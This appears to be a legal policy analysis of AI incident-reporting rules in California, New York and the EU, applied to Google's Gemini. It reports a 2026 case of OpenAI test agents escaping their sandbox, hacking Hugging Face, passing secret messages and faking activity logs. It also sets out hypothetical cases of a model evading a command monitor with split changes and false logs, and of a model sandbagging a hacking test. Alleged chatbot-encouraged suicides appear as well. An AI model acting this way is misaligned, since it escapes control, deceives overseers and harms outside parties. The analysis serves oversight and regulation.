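The federal government could also block the state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and Californian acts could be prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to persuade a court. Congress could block the laws directly. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from two House members that would bar states for three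 years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Whether that wording covers incident reports might be disputed, because many of them would concern how people use a model after its release. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, the 72-hour deadline will apply to Google from 1 January 2027.

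## Why the 2026 OpenAI break-in was held not reportable

California and New York share a definition of a critical safety incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. If Gemini agents that Google was evaluating did the same thing, Google could expect the same answer from Cal OES. But the officials never fully explained their reasoning, and one of the definition's four categories may well have applied.

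### The scale of the break-in

OpenAI had reduced its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. That count comes from Hugging Face and appears in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Two models were involved, one already public and one unreleased.

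METR investigated in August with OpenAI's permission. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score it.

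The agents reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed its own customers' data, or Hugging Face's customer data on a broad scale. There are no reports of injuries. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

### What California officials said

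At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, testified that the state knew about the recent incidents from voluntary public disclosures, not because of any reporting obligation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then asked him whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow did not answer yes or no. He said the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

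Snow also didn't specify which threshold he meant. He was referring to remarks by Bauer-Kahan, who had said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, which may refer to computing power. Bauer-Kahan had also said that the law requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If Snow meant computing power, his answer doesn't help determine which incidents count.

He more likely meant the harm. He testified that his staff had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the incidents, which would have been odd if he thought the law didn't cover them. A Cal OES spokesperson later referred to the kind of incident, not the size of the model, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

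Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed one anyway. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it doesn't identify those authorities. Snow's testimony shows that OpenAI and Cal OES were in contact by 10 August, but that contact may have begun after OpenAI's announcement and may not have included a formal report.

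### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and on a German website

Snow grouped the break-in with incidents at Anthropic and Meta and described all of them as voluntarily disclosed, but his remark about the threshold concerned only OpenAI.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems because somebody had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that the models believed they were still inside the exercise, and that one of them was not a frontier model. If she meant the term as SB 53 defines it, Anthropic would not have had to report that model's actions even if they had killed someone. Guru suggested that lawmakers consider whether the law's computing threshold is too high, since less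 capable models can now also do dangerous things.

Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents took over a German website. This seems to be Mission Local's own conclusion. Snow could hardly have ruled on the German case in August, since Reuters did not connect it to OpenAI until September.

### Three categories that require serious harm

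The category for theft of model weights did not apply. The agents used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems, but nobody is known to have taken the weights of an OpenAI model. The category also requires a death or an injury.

The break-in came closer to qualifying as a catastrophic risk that materialized, but it did not cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires. The agents' conduct matched two of the kinds that the law says can produce such a risk. They carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. Snow himself testified that no human had directed the intrusions.

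The break-in also looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, would not say whether it was one, because the term has technical and legal meanings and he could not give a categorical answer before the company finished its investigation. His answer would not have affected whether the break-in was reportable, since a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

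Bauer-Kahan complained that the law leaves "gaping holes". She made a small error in applying the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion to loss of control, for which a single injury is enough. But her complaint is fair, since an attack on a real company fell outside all three categories.

### Was it deception of the developer?

The remaining category applies even if no harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test for deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither Bauer-Kahan's summary of the law nor the California Assembly paper mentions this category. The paper describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Snow's answer did not mention deception either, so the officials may never have considered it.

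OpenAI could argue that the agents broke its rules without deceiving it. Getting through a flaw in a barrier is more like burglary than fraud, and if the agents deceived anyone by using stolen credentials, it was Hugging Face. The message board might have been only a way for the agents to coordinate. Lindsay described it as an improvised way to pass information between test runs.

The best evidence on the other side is Mission Local's report that the investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use these logs to monitor their models, so a model that falsifies them gives its developer false information and weakens that monitoring. The agents also left each other secret messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The messages alone may not amount to deception, but they make an innocent explanation of the faked logs less likely.

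SB 53 excludes deception during a test only if the test was designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safeguards turned down invites models to defeat controls of every kind, but it wanted them to defeat the controls in the exercise, not its own. The exclusion makes sense where a developer has set up a situation to see whether the model will deceive and is watching for it, but OpenAI had not planned for its models to attack a real company.

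It is harder to determine whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The main argument that it didn't comes from Lindsay's testimony. He said the break-in needed an unusual combination of the improvised message channel, a highly persistent model that existed only inside OpenAI, and tests run with reduced safeguards. He added that these conditions do not represent normal use. Hugging Face's analysis also found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, though more slowly. And faking a log to do better on a test does not show that an agent would try to cause a disaster.

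Those points are weaker than they seem. SB 53 covers risks from developing and using a model internally, so it matters little that customers get a safer version. The agents' motive is also little reassurance if they will attack outsiders for something as trivial as a test score. Hundreds of agents worked together on a real attack that nobody had ordered, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own tests until after the victim had stopped it. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour in the preceding weeks and had not corrected it in time. It is hard to see how a developer could learn this without raising its estimate of the chance that its models will one day do something much worse.

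OpenAI therefore at least arguably had a duty to report, and the case for that duty is stronger than the officials' remarks suggest. Timing may be part of the explanation. Snow testified before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. If OpenAI learned of them only during METR's investigation, its 15 days to report deception might have started then.

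METR's report cannot show whether OpenAI met such a deadline. The investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

Google could cite Snow's answer if its own agents did something similar, but a remark at a hearing is not a formal ruling. It does not bind the attorney general, who alone can sue over a missed report, or officials in New York, who will apply almost the same wording from January.

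### Whether the EU's Code required a report

The European rules come closer to covering the break-in. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, whose five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if nobody is hurt. The company knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so its initial report would have been due by 26 July. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable under the Act itself, but that future incidents may not be.

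The main objection is that the Act's reporting duty applies to models on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that, according to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released. The word "chiefly" leaves open whether the other model, which was public, contributed to the breach. If it did, the objection fails. Google would have a better argument if an unreleased Gemini model acted alone, though it has weakened that argument by signing the Code.

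OpenAI could also argue, as Google could over stolen weights, that the five-day deadline goes beyond the Act's own definition of a serious incident.

No one has said publicly whether OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face break-in. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the AI Office had requested information from AI companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests concerned issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring. She did not mention late or missing incident reports. Lawyers disagree about whether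 the AI Act applies to these incidents at all, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

OpenAI did file a report about the German website, a dormant wiki where its agents had published about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the report but would not say when it had arrived. The agents stole nothing and caused no measured harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent no formal report about another case, the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

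A company that reports one doubtful case and not another may have good reasons, but outsiders can't check them. The wiki report is probably the more useful example for Google, because it shows that a company can report an incident with no obvious victim.

### Can voluntary disclosure do the job?

Bauer-Kahan thought California would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than from SB 53 reports. Her view is reasonable, because a report under the law can be a short statement, while OpenAI let outside investigators study its agents' behaviour and promised to publish a full account.

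Developers often disclosed an incident only after outsiders had found it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility. Independent researchers found the activity on the wiki, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. Anthropic is a partial exception because it found its incidents by searching its own records, though only after OpenAI's announcement. If agents broke into a company that never noticed, disclosure under a voluntary system would depend on the developer choosing to announce it.

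Google DeepMind had not disclosed any similar event as of KQED's July report. As KQED noted, that doesn't mean there hadn't been one.

### Wiener's criticism and OpenAI's request

In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law, though more work remained. By September he was arguing that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the break-in because it had "multiple state pathways" that could have been triggered. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

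Wiener's remarks to Mission Local don't identify the pathways. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 made a failure of controls reportable if it increased the risk of critical harm. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours.

On 4 September, Wiener joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in calling for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact between companies would not by itself lead to more incident reports to the state.

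OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. On 22 August 2026 it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity rules (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*).

Better monitoring would help companies discover incidents sooner, and California's deadline starts at discovery, but a duty to monitor would not itself require companies to report what they find. If the legislature adopted only those two changes, the Hugging Face break-in would still fall outside the three categories that require harm, and the dispute about deception would remain. Lindsay told the August hearing that OpenAI supports requiring developers to report serious safety incidents, but did not propose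 a new definition. In September the company also promised a framework for disclosing incidents of this kind. The framework would matter most for events like the wiki takeover, where models misbehave but do no measurable damage.

### Newsom's order and the November proposals

In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He convened experts to recommend changes to state law and told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The order didn't change the reporting rules, because a governor can't rewrite a definition in a statute.

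The resulting recommendations were published on 18 November. According to the office of the Governor of California, they say the state should "expand safety incident reporting" and require companies to develop independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, and it could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

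The announcement's list of recommendations doesn't specify which further incidents companies would have to report, or how quickly. Those details matter because dropping the injury requirement for loss of control would have made the break-in reportable, while a shorter deadline alone would not have. Independent testing might reveal some incidents even without a new definition, but only if the testers could tell the state what they found.

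California lawmakers who questioned AI executives in October wanted a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to Leathley (2026), *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others concluded that the state would need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Any expansion of the reporting duty will need legislation, so for now Google has the same duties in California as it had in July.

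Google does not appear to have taken a public position on these proposals.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November he sued the company. In the suit, he blames the break-in on OpenAI's lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

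A win for the state would not add any event to the list that companies must report, but it would show that a company can be liable for an incident it had no duty to report. That could change how companies behave, and it could either encourage or discourage voluntary disclosure. Google's lawyers might advise telling the state early to show good faith, or they might advise saying as little as possible because anything the company disclosed could become evidence against it.

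## Which Gemini events would have to be reported

Much of the argument over OpenAI's break-in depended on single words in the law, and so does whether Google would have to report most things that could go wrong with Gemini. Two of the events below, a man's death and a child's breakdown, are the subject of lawsuits against Google. Google has published some of its own test results. The examples of hacking, lost files, theft, copying and deception are hypothetical.

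The American answers assume that Google used more than 10^26 operations to train the model in question.

### A death after conversations with Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, killed himself on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google and Alphabet in March 2026. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* describes the suit as the first wrongful death case over Gemini. Gavalas first used the chatbot for ordinary tasks such as help with his writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026).

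AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* summarizes the complaint, which alleges that after Gavalas upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, the chatbot told him it was a conscious superintelligence and called itself his wife. At the end of September it allegedly sent him on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport. O'Brien (2026), reporting with the Associated Press, writes that it allegedly told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy all records and witnesses. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* describes the complaint's allegation that Gemini urged him to take his own life after the mission failed. Google's systems allegedly flagged his account 38 times for self-harm or violence without anyone intervening.

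Google has in effect admitted that the conversations took place, but not that they caused the death. It said Gemini had identified itself as an AI and referred Gavalas to crisis hotlines several times, and it denied designing the chatbot to encourage violence or self-harm. In May 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a chatbot's outputs are not a suitable target for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In July it added that nobody can base such a claim on a "hazard" found in words and ideas, and it invoked the First Amendment (MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026)). Both arguments concern liability and could succeed even if Gemini contributed to the death, so they don't settle whether the death was reportable.

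The EU's Code of Practice sets a ten-day deadline for reporting deaths. Whether it covers Gavalas's death depends on the word "indirectly". If the transcripts match the complaint, Gemini's messages urged the act that killed him. That would be a far closer connection than the one between the badly written staff rota and a death on the ward.

The best argument against reporting suicides is weak when Gemini's own messages encouraged the suicide, which Google can check in its logs without waiting for a court. The argument is that a suicide is a person's own act and usually has several causes. Gemini has so many users that some will kill themselves after talking to it, whatever it told them. If every such death counted, the AI Office would receive many reports from which it could learn little about systemic risk. This is a good reason not to report a death merely because the person used Gemini.

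A court may never decide the question. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits by teenagers' families, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. If companies had to report only incidents with a proven cause, regulators might never learn of deaths like these.

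Even so, Google may not have owed the AI Office a report on Gavalas's death. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to fall within the grace period for older models, and it is unclear whether the AI Office expects reports of deaths in Florida. Google should report a similar death in Lisbon after conversations with Gemini 3 or Gemini 4, because neither issue would arise.

### Was it a loss of control?

In California and New York, a single death is reportable only if it followed theft of the model's weights, tampering with them, or a loss of control. Nobody alleges that anyone interfered with the weights, so whether the death is reportable depends on the meaning of "control", which neither state defines.

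A lawyer for the state could reasonably argue that Google lost control of Gemini. Google says it did not design Gemini to encourage self-harm. If Gemini did so anyway, and 38 flags failed to stop it, Google did not have the control needed to protect Gavalas. The act does not limit loss of control to cases where a model escapes to another computer.

This reading would cover too much. Developers don't want their models to give any dangerous answer, so every dangerous answer would count as a loss of control and become reportable if it caused even one minor injury. The threshold of more than 50 casualties would then be almost pointless. Gemini also remained on Google's servers, and Google could have closed the account at any time, so any failure was one of supervision rather than an inability to stop the model. The act also covers only a loss of control "causing" death or injury, which is narrower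 than the EU's "directly or indirectly". A death like this one is therefore probably not reportable in either state.

SB 53 may also not apply because it took effect three months after Gavalas died. However, its reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and Google may have learned the facts only when his father sued. A regulator could therefore argue that the duty applied in March 2026, but courts are usually reluctant to apply new duties to earlier events.

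The alleged airport plan might have been reportable in California if Gavalas had carried it out and killed sixty people. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder if a human had committed it. A person who talks somebody else into a killing can be guilty of murder. Google would answer that a human had decided and acted. The state could reply that a deluded man following a chatbot's orders was not overseeing it, which seems the stronger argument. Since the plan failed, it was at most a near miss, and neither the states nor the Code requires Google to report near misses separately.

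Section 5.2 of Google's framework would not have applied to the death. Its process starts when a model is assessed as having "reached" a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The most relevant CCL, which Google DeepMind still labels exploratory, covers harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this is expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The complaint describes a profound change in one man's beliefs, which is not evidence of harm on that scale.

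### A child who survived

The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma, sued Google in early November 2026. BNN Bloomberg reported that her school had blocked the Gemini app on her laptop, but that she could still reach Google's AI tools through Google Search. On 17 March 2026 the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". Her mother logged into Emma's account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened.

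*Emma v. Google* (2026), an account by Emma's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, alleges that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. By March she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages with it. Google says it is reviewing the claims and takes them very seriously, and argues that the search tool has safeguards against self-harm. The suit has since moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

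The Code gives Google 15 days to report "serious" harm to a person's health, including mental health. An acute crisis that nearly ended in suicide would surely be serious. A reasonable suspicion of a link to Gemini is enough to require a report, even if Google could argue that adolescents become ill for many reasons and that Emma might have done so without Gemini.

The grace period is also less likely to help Google here. According to the EdTech Law Center, Emma's heavy use began in December 2025, the month Google released Gemini 3 Flash. If Google first learned of the case from a complaint it received on 4 November, and the complaint contained enough to make it suspect a link, its report was due by 19 November. The remaining objection is that Emma lives in North Carolina.

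Californian and New York law both require "bodily injury", so a psychological crisis alone would not count, however grave. The self-harm that the complaint also mentions might count. But both laws would again require that Google had lost control of Gemini, so the conclusion is the same as for Gavalas. Section 5.2 doesn't apply either, because one child's crisis does not show that a model has reached a CCL.

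Emma's case is also relevant to how Google learns about incidents. The complaint alleges that Google lets adults see full transcripts of their own conversations but withholds students' transcripts from schools and parents. If that is right, the people most likely to tell Google about a child in danger cannot see what Gemini told the child. In Emma's case, the warning came from another company's software and went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier.

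KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reported that Google updated Gemini's safeguards on suicide and self-harm the month after the Gavalas suit. The Code requires a company to include such steps in its report to the AI Office. Google's announcement didn't mention the lawsuits.

### Hackers who use Gemini

Suppose a state-backed group uses Gemini to translate its phishing emails into Dutch and to repair faulty malware. The group then breaks into a port authority in the Netherlands and copies its cargo records. Google's staff make the connection months later, when they recognize the code in malware published by a security company.

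The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would apply if Gemini's involvement "led to" the breach. The repaired malware probably meets that test, because the break-in depended on it. The translation is more doubtful because, although it may have made the emails more convincing, the group could have found another translator.

Although the Code makes no exception for help that an attacker could have obtained elsewhere, Google might extend the same argument to the malware and say the hackers could have used a rival's model. A more promising objection, which Google could also raise over stolen weights, is that the five-day deadline goes beyond the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident.

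Whether Google has to report also depends on what it can find out. If its staff notice someone using Gemini to repair malware and close the account, they may never learn whether the malware reached a victim, and they would then have no incident to report.

California and New York would not require Google to report the stolen cargo records, since nobody was injured and the loss was far below $1 billion. If the group had instead shut down the port and destroyed property worth $2 billion, the duty to report would depend on "oversight", as in the water plant case. Google would probably have to report the attack only if the hackers had left a Gemini agent to carry it out alone.

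Whether Section 5.2 applied would again depend on whether the model had reached a CCL. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind measures how much additional severe harm a model makes likely, compared with a world without generative AI. Help with one intrusion is weak evidence of such additional harm. Under the framework, a history of attempted misuse can affect how strong Google's safeguards must be for a model at a CCL, but it is not a reason to tell a government.

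### An agent that deletes its user's files

Google's coding agents, such as Gemini CLI and Antigravity, can run commands on a user's computer. Suppose a photographer in Milan asks one of them to delete temporary files and it erases her whole drive, including ten years of pictures she had not backed up.

Under the Code this could be "serious harm to property", with a 15-day reporting deadline. California's act defines property as "tangible or intangible", which would include digital pictures. The EU AI Act has no such definition, so Google could argue that files are not property. That argument would exclude much of the damage software does, and a regulator is unlikely to accept it.

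The word "serious" is a bigger obstacle. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that the term "serious incident" was abstract until the Commission published its draft guidance. That guidance covers only high-risk systems, though Latham & Watkins suggests that companies subject to both sets of rules may use it as a reference point. Losing an afternoon's work that the photographer can restore is not serious harm by any sensible test. Permanently losing her archive might be, particularly if she earned her living from it. A company losing its only customer database would be a clearer case, and might also infringe EU data protection law.

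The Code would still cover the case if Google pointed out that she had given the agent permission to delete files. An agent can contribute to a loss even if its user also made a mistake.

Neither California nor New York would require a report, because nobody suffered an "injury". They might not require one even if an agent accidentally deleted data worth $2 billion. The loss would have to come from one of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and an accidental deletion is not obviously a cyberattack or a theft. The state would therefore have to show that the agent was "evading" its user's control, which would be plausible if it had carried on after the user ordered it to stop, but not if it had simply misinterpreted an instruction.

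The framework has no Critical Capability Level (CCL) for careless deletion. If an agent hid its mistake from the photographer, that would still not meet the Californian and New York test for deception, which covers only deception of the model's developer.

### Stealing Gemini and copying it

If thieves copied the weights of a Gemini model from Google's servers but had not yet used them, California and New York would not require a report, because nobody would have suffered an "injury". The Code would give Google five days to report the theft, although Google could again question whether the AI Act covers it.

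The Code defines such a theft, or exfiltration, broadly as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage (European Commission, 2025). Under this definition, an intruder who opened the weight files without removing anything would still have exfiltrated them.

Section 5.2 could also apply to a theft. If the stolen model had reached the CCL for cyberattacks, the thieves could run it without Google's monitoring and train away its refusals. The risk would then be "unmitigated" in a way it had not been while the model was on Google's servers. If the section's other conditions were also met, Google would aim to tell a government. Section 5.2 would not apply to the theft of a model that had reached no CCL, even if the thief was a hostile state.

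A rival company could distill Gemini by opening thousands of accounts, sending it ten million questions and training its own model on the answers. The rival may end up with many of Gemini's abilities and few of its safeguards, which is part of what makes theft dangerous. But it would not have accessed Gemini's weights, and both the state definition and the Code's definition of exfiltration depend on that word.

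The strongest argument for reporting is that the Code's category is "a serious cybersecurity breach", and exfiltration is only one example of it. If the rival had taken over other customers' accounts to send its questions, Google would have suffered a breach in the ordinary sense. If the rival had paid for its own accounts, it would be better described as a customer breaking its contract. Using queries to reconstruct some of the actual weights would be harder to classify, because the rival would have obtained part of the model without entering the systems where Google stores it.

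Section 5.2 does not cover distillation, because it concerns what Google has found about its own model, and a rival's distilled copy does not change those findings.

### A test that crosses a threshold

Google has published several results of this kind, including those for the three Gemini models that reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL. These are Google's own findings, unlike the allegations in the lawsuits.

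None of them was an incident under the Code, because a test result has not "led to" any harm. Nor was any of them a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened. They weren't critical safety incidents either, because California and New York require "harm" resulting from a catastrophe, and a dangerous capability is only a reason to fear one.

Google's framework also doesn't call for telling a government when a model reaches an alert threshold or a Tracked Capability Level (TCL). When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind promises to assess how close the model is to the CCL and to form a response plan. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable, that plan may include moving the threshold.

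Reaching a CCL is the one result for which the framework goes further than the incident rules. Suppose tests show that a new, unreleased Gemini model has reached the CCL for biological weapons, and Google has not yet built safeguards for it. This is not an incident under any of the three laws, but section 5.2 may apply because the risk is "unmitigated". Google could still argue that a model kept inside the company poses no material risk to the public. That is a fair argument if Google's security is good, which a government might want to check for itself.

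One CCL, the first level for accelerating AI research, doesn't depend on a test. A model reaches it once people have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind says it may judge this partly from its own progress. A model could therefore reach the level gradually, through Google's ordinary work, without an alarming result on any particular day.

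### Gemini deceiving Google

Suppose Google's engineers use an unreleased Gemini model to write training software, and a second program monitors the commands the model runs. The model works out which commands the monitor flags. It then splits a forbidden change into small, innocent-looking steps and writes false entries in its log. An engineer discovers this three weeks later. Nobody is hurt and no data leaves the company.

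The American laws are stricter than the Code about one event, a model using deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test, to get around the developer's monitoring. Google wouldn't have to establish that the model intended to deceive, because the definition refers to the model's techniques. It would still have to determine whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

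Google's strongest argument against reporting would be that the forbidden change was trivial. The change might only have let the model skip a slow check, and the engineers might be able to fix the problem in a day. The argument for reporting is that a model able to hide a trivial change could hide a dangerous one, and that this model deceived its monitor for three weeks. This argument is stronger if the model had access to security systems or to the training of its successor. In that case, Google ought to report within 15 days in California and, from January, within 72 hours in New York. If the model had hidden one failed software test from one engineer, Google could reasonably decide not to report it.

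The act arguably covers a model that recognizes a test of its hacking skills and deliberately does badly, though this case is harder. As with OpenAI's hacking test, the exclusion for deception tests should not apply. Google could argue that a skills test is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. But Google uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a model that fakes a low score may reach the public with too few of them. Faking the score would therefore be good evidence of an increased risk.

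The Code's definition of deception explicitly includes this behaviour, in which a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms. But deception is not among the harms that start a reporting deadline. Google would have to report the episode to the AI Office only if it "led to" one of those harms, for example if the model had used the false log entries to copy its own weights to an outside server. Even then, Google could argue that the AI Act's reporting duty does not cover an unreleased model.

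Under the framework, Google handles such behaviour internally. Google DeepMind has a TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards. Reaching this TCL leads to periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk internal use, but TCLs do not trigger section 5.2. If Google caught Gemini deceiving its staff and concluded that the model might undermine human control, it would therefore still have no stated aim of telling a government unless the model had also reached a CCL.

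### The answers compared

The words in quotation marks are those on which each answer turns.

| Event | Status | EU Code | California and New York | Section 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's death | Death not in dispute; Gemini's role alleged | Probably, within 10 days ("indirectly"), but perhaps not for Gavalas | Probably not ("control") | No ("reached") |
| A child's psychological crisis | Alleged | Probably, within 15 days ("serious"), if harm outside the EU counts | Probably not ("control") | No ("reached") |
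| Hackers use Gemini in a break-in | Hypothetical | Yes, within 5 days, if its help "led to" a serious breach | Only for a catastrophe, and usually only without human "oversight" | No ("reached") |
| An agent deletes a user's files | Hypothetical | Within 15 days if the loss is "serious" | No ("injury") | No ("reached") |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Hypothetical | Yes, within 5 days ("exfiltration"), though Google could dispute it | No ("injury") | Possibly, if the model is at a CCL ("unmitigated") |
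| Copying through mass queries | Hypothetical | Probably not ("weights") | No ("weights") | No ("reached") |
| Test reaches an alert threshold or TCL | Google has published alert-threshold results | No ("led to") | No ("harm") | No ("reached") |
| Test reaches a CCL | Hypothetical | No ("led to") | No ("harm") | Possibly ("unmitigated") |
| Gemini deceives Google internally | Hypothetical | Not unless it "led to" a listed harm | Yes, if it shows "materially increased" risk | Not unless the model is also at a CCL ("reached") |

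Google does not appear to have publicly acknowledged filing an incident report about Gemini with any authority. These reports are confidential, so it may have filed one without the public knowing. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the takeover of the German wiki, but it does not generally announce who has filed.

The lawsuits give Google another reason not to report. A full report to the AI Office on the Gavalas or Emma case would include a root cause analysis, and the families' lawyers might ask for a copy.

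## What the framework leaves undecided while the deadlines run

Even if Google wants to report an incident, someone there has to notice it, work out which laws cover it and send the right notice to the right office, sometimes within three days. A theft of Gemini's weights that later leads to an injury is a good test of how much the Frontier Safety Framework would help with this work, because the deadlines in the EU, California and New York would start at different times.

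### A theft in April and an injury in May

On Monday 5 April 2027, a Google engineer receives an automated alert about an unusually large transfer from the servers that store a Gemini model. Two days later, security staff confirm that somebody has copied the weights. The model is on general release in Europe and New York, and Google used more than 10^26 operations to train it.

The thieves train away the model's refusals. On 6 May they use the model to break into the control system of a food factory in Ghent and override a boiler's safety limits. Escaping steam puts a worker in hospital with burns. Google knows nothing about this until the following Tuesday, when a security company sends it files from the attackers' server. A Google analyst finds the stolen weights and records of the attack among the files, and reads about the worker in the Belgian press. A day later she finds plans for an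 attack on a second Belgian factory. Google's lawyers open a review and finish it on 17 May.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Deadlines that start | What Google has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 5 April, 10 a.m. | The engineer sees the alert | EU, 5 days, if the alert alone makes a theft reasonably likely: ends Sat 10 April | Is this an incident? |
| Wed 7 April, 4 p.m. | Staff confirm the theft | EU, 5 days at the latest: ends Mon 12 April | Who files with the AI Office? Should Google warn any other government? |
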